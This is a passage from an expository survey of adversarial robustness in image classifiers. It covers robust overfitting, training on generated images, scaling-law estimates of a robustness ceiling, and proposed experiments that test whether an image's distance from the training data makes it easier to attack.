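The experimenters also varied the size of the training set, from 1,000 images to the full set. On CIFAR-10 and its altered versions, robust accuracy on test images rose with every increase and hadn't levelled off at the full 50,000. On most versions of MNIST, it stopped improving at about 27,000. The coverage hypothesis predicts the CIFAR-10 result, but a general shortage of data would also explain it, because a larger training set both brings test images closer to the training data and gives the network more examples.

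Xiong and colleagues report that finer labels, such as "cat" and "dog" instead of "animal", may improve robustness because they help a network represent similar images more compactly. Finer labels don't change the images, so D in a fixed embedding would stay the same.

### Adding real and generated images

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for robust overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images. None improved much on stopping training at the best epoch; only additional data did. When they added 500,000 images from another collection, labeled by an ordinarily trained classifier, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

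In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on a mixture of real images and images generated by networks that had learned from small datasets. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points against ℓ∞ attacks and 6.7 points against ℓ2 attacks.

They also prove a limit on how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real images. Let r(x) be the distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. By the triangle inequality, two images of the same class that are a distance t apart have values of r that differ by at most t. Now pair the generated images of each class with real ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This smallest average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, W. If both sets contain the classes in equal proportions,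 averaging over the pairs gives

|average r on real images − average r on generated images| ≤ W

If the average safe distance is 0.5 on generated images and W is 0.2, then it is at least 0.3 on real ones.

This is an averaged form of the local version of the coverage hypothesis, and it holds for any classifier. But W is in the same units as the perturbation budget ε, and two photographs of the same class usually differ by far more than ε, so the guaranteed minimum is probably zero for realistic images. The theorem explains why closer generated images could help, but it doesn't predict by how much.

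W is also difficult to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues rank generators by another measure, which they call ARC. They train a discriminator, a network that tells real images from generated ones, while an attacker perturbs both kinds by up to ε. As ε grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and that level:

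ARC = ∫ (accuracy of the best discriminator at ε − ½) dε

For example, suppose the real set and the generated set each contain one image, and the two images are 0.4 apart. An attacker can make them identical once ε reaches 0.2. Accuracy is 100% below that point and 50% above it, so ARC is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. W is 0.4, four times ARC.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that, in general, W is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC guarantees that the two sets are far apart, but they may also be far apart when ARC is small. The case for using ARC is mainly empirical. Sehwag and colleagues report that it correctly ranks generators by how much robustness carries over to real images, while the commonly used Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of the two sets, does not. Without perturbations, a discriminator with only four layers could recognize the output of every generator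 almost perfectly, so its accuracy couldn't be used to rank them either.

They also used the discriminator's scores to select individual generated images, preferring those closest to the real data. This worked better than selecting at random. Few experiments select training images by a kind of distance, and this one uses distance to the real data as a whole, not to a particular test image.

### Scaling up

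Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the use of generated images much further. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images each, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 (very close to the real images) to 35.54 (visibly worse). They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

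L = a/Nᵘ + b/Mᵛ + E

N is the number of weights in the network and M is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, though the values of b and E depend on the quality of the images. The formula was fitted on four of the generator settings and also accurately predicted the loss for two others.

More images help less when they are of poor quality. According to the fits, most additional computing power should go towards a larger network when using the worst generator, whereas with good generators network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained on more images with the same computing power, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point above the previous record.

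Their best network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024. Its attack success rate was therefore 21%, less than half the 47.5% implied by the Mądry group's 2017 results.

Another of their networks trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%. The generator was itself trained on real images, so its output contained little new information about the world and mostly filled in the space around and between those images. This fits the density version of the coverage hypothesis well. Generated images could also help by preventing robust overfitting, since a network that trains on most images only once has less opportunity to memorize them.

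### A ceiling below 100%

As N and M grow without limit, the first two terms of the formula approach zero and only E remains. For generated images of perfect quality, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In that limit, every test image would have training images arbitrarily close to it, so poor coverage couldn't explain the failures on the remaining 10% or so of images.

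Bartoldson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

To understand the remaining failures, the research team examined the 2,629 test images that its best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

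Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if one person recognized the original class with high confidence or at least two of the four classifiers predicted it. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the object into something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

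The study is small, and the participants were members of the team, but it casts doubt on the theory's assumption that no perturbation within the usual budget changes an image's true class. Yang and colleagues found that the images in the dataset are far apart, but an attacker can create new images between them.

It also affects how to read a binned curve for a very robust network. Of the 2,629 failures, about 632 were misclassified even without an attack, which leaves about 1,997 successful attacks. The invalid images could make up as much as 36% of these. No training set could prevent such successes, and if they are more common among images that lie between classes, they alone could make the curve slope. The problem is probably smaller for the networks in the 2019 curves, because earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

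### Larger datasets and unfamiliar images

Training sets for general-purpose vision networks are far larger than CIFAR-10. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 standard networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks have no ε and don't use the network's gradients. They include visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, as well as artistic renditions of the objects. With M as the number of training images, the average attack success rate in per cent followed

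S = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ M

The fitted attack success rate falls by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data, from 36% at the small end to 23% at the large end. This is weak evidence about the effect of data alone, because networks with more training data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). A tenfold increase in network size went with a drop of 13.4 points. The network with the lowest rate, 10.3%, was a version of DINOv2, which learned from a carefully selected collection of images. Two networks trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

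Blurred photographs and artistic renditions differ from most training images, so these attacks partly measure robustness under distribution shift, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. Sehwag and colleagues' theorem also applies here, because it limits how much the average safe distance can change between any two sets of images with the same mix of classes. But a network can also do worse on shifted images because they are harder to defend. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* reports that making CIFAR-10 images brighter or darker substantially changed robust accuracy, even after retraining on the altered images, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks barely changed. A drop in robustness on darker photographs may therefore have little to do with their distance from the training set.

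Zimmerli and colleagues also tested how far robustness extends beyond the changes seen in training. They trained ResNet-50 networks further on ImageNet, with geometric masks over half of the images, and then attacked them with new masks. Their robustness carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in different colours. How well training covers a new image can therefore depend on how the image differs from the training images, which a single distance such as D doesn't show.

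## How to test whether distance itself matters

A study could show whether distance itself makes an image easier to attack by both changing the training data and measuring distance to it. The binned curves were measured without changing the training data, and the retraining experiments did not measure distance. The table lists five designs for a study that does both, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it rules out | Networks to train | Status |
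|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement | Weak attacks, duplicates and circular distances | None | Separate parts done |
| Adjustment | Class differences and other measured confounds | None | Proposal |
| Placebo distance | Typicality in general | One, on half the data | Proposal |
| Two halves | Every fixed property of the test image | Two per split | Proposal |
| Removing neighbours | Chance differences in which images happen to have close neighbours | About 25 | Done for ordinary accuracy, not for robustness |

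### Better measurement

Zhang and colleagues already varied k and compared two embeddings. A repeat of their experiment could start by replacing the attack with AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench uses. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images, so an ensemble misses fewer vulnerable ones.

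They ran AutoAttack on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network and measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The attack success rate was therefore 49.5%, compared with 37.9% in the binned-curve experiment. If both groups tested the same network, the earlier attack missed about 116 vulnerable images in every 1,000, more than the Mądry group's own results implied.

On MNIST, the overall rate hardly changes. AutoAttack left the Mądry group's network with 88.50% robust accuracy, an attack success rate of 10.2%. But Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, while the best single gradient-based attack left it at 90.57%. This gap suggests gradient masking, possibly caused by the network's thresholding filters. Croce and colleagues have AutoAttack print a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. For one network that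 met this condition, repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts cut robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. An MNIST curve should include these repeated Square Attack runs.

The next improvement is to record the smallest successful perturbation for each image instead of success at a single ε. Suppose the smallest perturbations are spread evenly from 4/255 to 12/255 among images near the training data, and from 2/255 to 10/255 among distant images. At ε = 8/255, attacks succeed on 50% of the near images and 75% of the distant ones. At 2/255 they succeed on no images in either group, and at 12/255 they succeed on every image in both. The same difference between the groups can therefore make the curve of success rate against distance steep or flat, depending on ε.

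Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the same argument about comparisons between networks. When they varied ε on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy at every budget:

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Here d(x) is the smallest successful perturbation found for image x, or zero if the network misclassifies x without an attack. Any one attack may overestimate this size, so the method runs several and keeps the smallest result for each image. Under ℓ∞, these ensembles of attacks matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks. An experimenter could group images by their distance to the training data and, for each group, plot the share of images with d(x) above each perturbation size. If distance weakens robustness, the lines for more distant groups should fall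 at smaller perturbations.

Measuring the distances also requires a feature extractor that has not learned the dataset's classes from the same training images. One candidate is CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's embeddings to find the training images closest to a test image in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They compared embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which removes the effect of embedding length, as scaling every embedding to length 1 does. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than typical web images, so an experimenter should check by eye that the nearest neighbours look alike.

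Removing duplicates may affect more images than the 3.3% that Barz and Denzler found. In a broader search described in *Datamodels* (2022), nine people compared each CIFAR-10 test image with ten candidate training images. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the reviewers judged that a training image showed the same scene. Drawing the curve with a Wilson interval on every bar, both with and without these images, would show how much of the slope depends on them.

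### Adjusting for other properties

A better-measured curve can still rise because distant images belong to harder classes or produce unusual embeddings. Logistic regression can compare images that are alike in these respects:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a_c + b·D + e·‖h(x)‖ + m·M

P is the probability that an attack succeeds at a fixed ε, ‖h(x)‖ is the length of the embedding before scaling, and M is a measure of margin. Each class c has its own constant, a_c, so b measures how attack success varies with distance within a class. In the earlier example where attacks succeeded on 20% of class A and 60% of class B at every distance, the class constants would account for the whole rise and b would be zero.

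This analysis needs no new training, because an experimenter could fit the equation to each of the networks already in RobustBench. The collection included 39 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks when Croce and colleagues described it in 2021. Croce and colleagues found that robustness tends to differ less between classes in networks that are more robust overall. If class differences caused most of the slope, the slope should therefore be smaller for those networks, and adding the class constants should change it less.

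The equation could also split D into two distances, one to the nearest training images of the same class and one to the nearest training images of other classes. The coverage hypothesis predicts that a larger distance to the same class makes attacks easier, even among images equally far from other classes.

### Why margin is a hard case

The margin can't be used directly in the equation, however much data is available, because it determines whether a perfect attack succeeds. An experimenter would have to use a related quantity instead, such as how far the correct class's score leads on the unaltered image, or the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinarily trained network. Another option is the distance to another class's region, which Salvatore and colleagues measured, although their search gives only an upper limit on it.

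Whether to control for a variable depends on its place in the order of cause and effect. Under the coverage hypothesis, the training set contains few images like the test image, so training leaves the decision boundary close to it, and this small margin lets the attack succeed. Comparing only images with equal margins would therefore remove a real effect of distance.

Under the ambiguity explanation, a test image is far from the training data and close to the decision boundary because it lies between classes. The attack succeeds because the boundary is close, and distance to the training data has no effect. Without the adjustment, an analysis would wrongly attribute the attack's success to that distance.

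Both causal orders can produce exactly the same results, as in this invented example.

| | Near images: successes / attacked | Distant images: successes / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 200 / 250 (80%) | 600 / 750 (80%) |
| Large margin | 150 / 750 (20%) | 50 / 250 (20%) |
| All | 350 / 1,000 (35%) | 650 / 1,000 (65%) |

Attack success rises by 30 percentage points from near to distant images, but it doesn't rise at all after adjustment for the margin. If distance reduces the margin, the effect of distance is the full 30 points, but if ambiguity causes both the distance and the smaller margin, the effect is zero. The data in the table fit both explanations equally well.

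Adjusting for margin may remove part of a real effect. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found an especially strong correlation between two of their five measures, adversarial distance and retraining stability. They suggest that both reflect distance to the decision boundary, since an attack moves the image and further training moves the boundary. An image's margin may therefore depend partly on how well the training data supports its classification, which is close to what coverage means.

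Adjusting for ambiguity would be better. An experimenter could show each unaltered test image to ten people and record how many choose a class other than its label. Their answers don't depend on the network's training set, so this adjustment wouldn't remove any effect that distance has through margin. The CIFAR-10 test set would require 100,000 judgements, which is about the number of images people assessed in Carlini and colleagues' study. But some images may be difficult for networks and easy for people, and this adjustment would miss them.

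### A placebo distance

The distance from a test image to images that the network never saw can serve as a control. An experimenter could split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two sets of 25,000, train a network on one set, and calculate two distances for every test image. D_seen is the distance to the images used in training, and D_unseen is the distance to the others.

The two sets must be the same size, because nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a set grows. They must also come from the same source. CINIC-10, which resembles CIFAR-10, includes images from another source, so it would be a poor comparison set. The generated images that improve robustness are also unsuitable, because the generators were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. The feature extractor should not have been trained on either half, because it may then cluster that half's images more tightly.

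If attack success rises just as steeply with D_unseen as with D_seen, then D measures how typical an image is, and training on nearby images doesn't explain the slope. A typical cat image is close to other cat images whether or not the network trained on them.

The comparison has to be precise, because random halves of one collection are sparse in much the same places. Suppose the two distances have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, and that attack success depends linearly on D_seen alone. The curve for D_unseen will then be 95% as steep. A 40-point rise along the D_seen curve becomes 38 points along the D_unseen curve, a difference that is easy to miss even though coverage causes the entire effect.

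One remedy is to use k = 1. An average over 1,000 neighbours is nearly the same for both halves, but the single nearest image can be much closer in one of them. Another is to fit both distances together:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a + b₁·D_seen + b₂·D_unseen

If only typicality matters, b₁ and b₂ should differ only by chance, because the images were split into halves at random. If b₁ were clearly larger than b₂, that would show that training on nearby images matters.

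### Training on two halves

A second network can be trained on the unseen half. Each test image can then be attacked on both networks, one of which was trained on the half containing the image's closer neighbours. If distance matters, attacks should fail more often on that network.

This comparison controls for every fixed property of the test image, including its class, ambiguity, contrast and any error in its label, because both networks are tested on the same image. A blurry photo of a cat may be easy to attack on both networks, but the blur can't explain why only the network with the more distant training neighbours fails.

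Suppose both networks correctly classify 2,000 test images, and an experimenter attacks each image under both. Of these images, 1,000 are robust under both networks, 800 are robust under neither, and 200 are robust under only one. The first 1,800 don't favour either network, so the test uses the remaining 200. If distance had no effect, about 100 of them would be robust under the network with the nearer half. Suppose the actual number is 130. The standard deviation expected by chance is √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07, so

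z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

A result this far from 100 in either direction would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests. The share is 65%, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 71%.

With the nearer half, 1,130 of the 2,000 images (56.5%) are robust, compared with 1,070 (53.5%) with the more distant half. This difference of three percentage points is much smaller than the z-value might suggest, but random halves also differ little in distance. If the average difference in distance is 0.1, three points correspond to 30 points per unit of distance. If the ordinary binned curve for these networks rises by 40 points per unit and the effect of distance is linear, distance would account for roughly three quarters of the slope, and fixed properties of the images would account for the rest.

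The expected number isn't always 100. One network may be more robust overall, and its half may also be nearer to most of the 200 images. If network A is the robust one for 120 of them and its half is the nearer one for 120, chance alone gives

(120 × 120 + 80 × 80) / 200 = 104

matches. The calculation of z also treats the 200 images as independent, although all of them involve the same two networks. Repeating the experiment with ten random splits would show how much the result varies. That takes 20 training runs, each on half the usual data.

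Comparing k = 1 with k = 100 could help distinguish the local and density versions of the coverage hypothesis. A test image's single nearest neighbour falls in one half of the training data, while its 100 nearest neighbours typically divide about 54 to 46 between the halves. For many images, the half containing the nearest neighbour will have fewer of the 100. The local version predicts that these images will be more robust under the network trained on that half, and the density version predicts the opposite.

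However, a split of 54 to 46 is a small difference in density, so random halves are a weak test of the density version. An experimenter could increase the difference by assigning whole clusters of similar training images to one half or the other. The halves would then differ in content as well as distance, so the experiment would need several different assignments to average out the differences in content.

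### Removing an image's nearest neighbours

The most direct test changes the distance on purpose. An experimenter chooses some test images as targets, removes their nearest training images, and retrains the network. Removing data can reduce robustness everywhere, so other networks train without an equal number of randomly chosen images from the same classes. The effect of losing close neighbours is

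average d(x) after random removal − average d(x) after removal of the neighbours

where d(x) is again the smallest successful perturbation and the average is over the targets and several training runs. A positive result means that close training images protected the targets.

Retraining separately for every test image would take thousands of runs, so each run should test many targets at once. Removing the 50 nearest neighbours of each of 200 targets takes out at most 10,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The targets should have separate sets of neighbours, so that a removal for one target doesn't affect another. Three kinds of removal would distinguish the versions of the coverage hypothesis. The entries below give the expected harm from each compared with random removal.

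| Explanation | Remove the nearest image | Remove the 50 nearest | Remove the 2nd to 50th nearest, keep the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal coverage | Only if the nearest image is a near-copy | Only if there were near-copies | None if the nearest image is a near-copy |
| Local coverage | Large if the next image is much farther away | Large | Little |
| Density | Little | Large | Almost as large |
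| Typicality alone | None | None | None |

The most informative case removes the training images around the target except the nearest one, which leaves D unchanged at k = 1. If the target stays robust, one close image is enough to protect it, as the local version claims. If it becomes vulnerable, its robustness depended on many similar images.

If distance explains the whole binned curve, the size of the effect should also match the curve's slope. For example, if the curve rises by 40 points per unit of D and removing neighbours increases D by 0.5, attack success on the targets should rise by about 20 points. A smaller rise would mean that distance explains only part of the curve.

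Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar test of CLIP's accuracy without attacks. They first plotted accuracy on a test set of sketches, binned by similarity to the training images. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% on sketches with duplicates in the training data. They then removed between 50 and 150 million of about 200 million training images and retrained. Accuracy on the sketches fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to the sketches first than when they removed images at random.

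A more selective removal had a much smaller effect. For each sketch, they removed only the training images that were more similar to it than any image in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training data, and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, they would have expected an accuracy of about 14%. They concluded that close matches in the training data contribute to CLIP's accuracy but don't explain most of it. The fall of 5.4 points isn't directly comparable with the curve's 34-point range, because the removal didn't move every sketch from one end of the curve to the other. The result still shows why an experimenter should compare the measured effect with the one the slope predicts.

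A weak effect could also mean that the embedding picks out the wrong training images. *Datamodels* estimates how few CIFAR-10 training images must be removed to make an ordinarily trained network misclassify a given test image. The researchers trained networks on many random subsets and fitted a linear model of how each training image affects the result. For 20% of the test images they studied, removing 40 images chosen with this model was enough. The other selection methods they tried, including distance in an embedding, all required more than 600. If the same is true under adversarial training, removing the 50 nearest images may leave most of the important ones in place.

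Ordinary training may be a poor guide here. Xu and colleagues found that leaving atypical images out of adversarial training improved robust accuracy on typical test images, but the same images did no harm in ordinary training. Removing neighbours could therefore make a target safer, especially if the neighbours belong to another class. The main test should remove only neighbours from the target's own class, and the random removals should match them in memorization score as well as class. Otherwise, the two groups of networks might differ in how many atypical images they trained on.

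The test needs repeated runs to measure a small effect. With 200 targets and one run of each kind, a difference in attack success of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance if the outcomes are independent. Doing five runs for each of the three removals and each of the two matching random removals (200 and 10,000 images) takes 25 runs. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, so these 25 runs take about as much as 200 ordinary ones.
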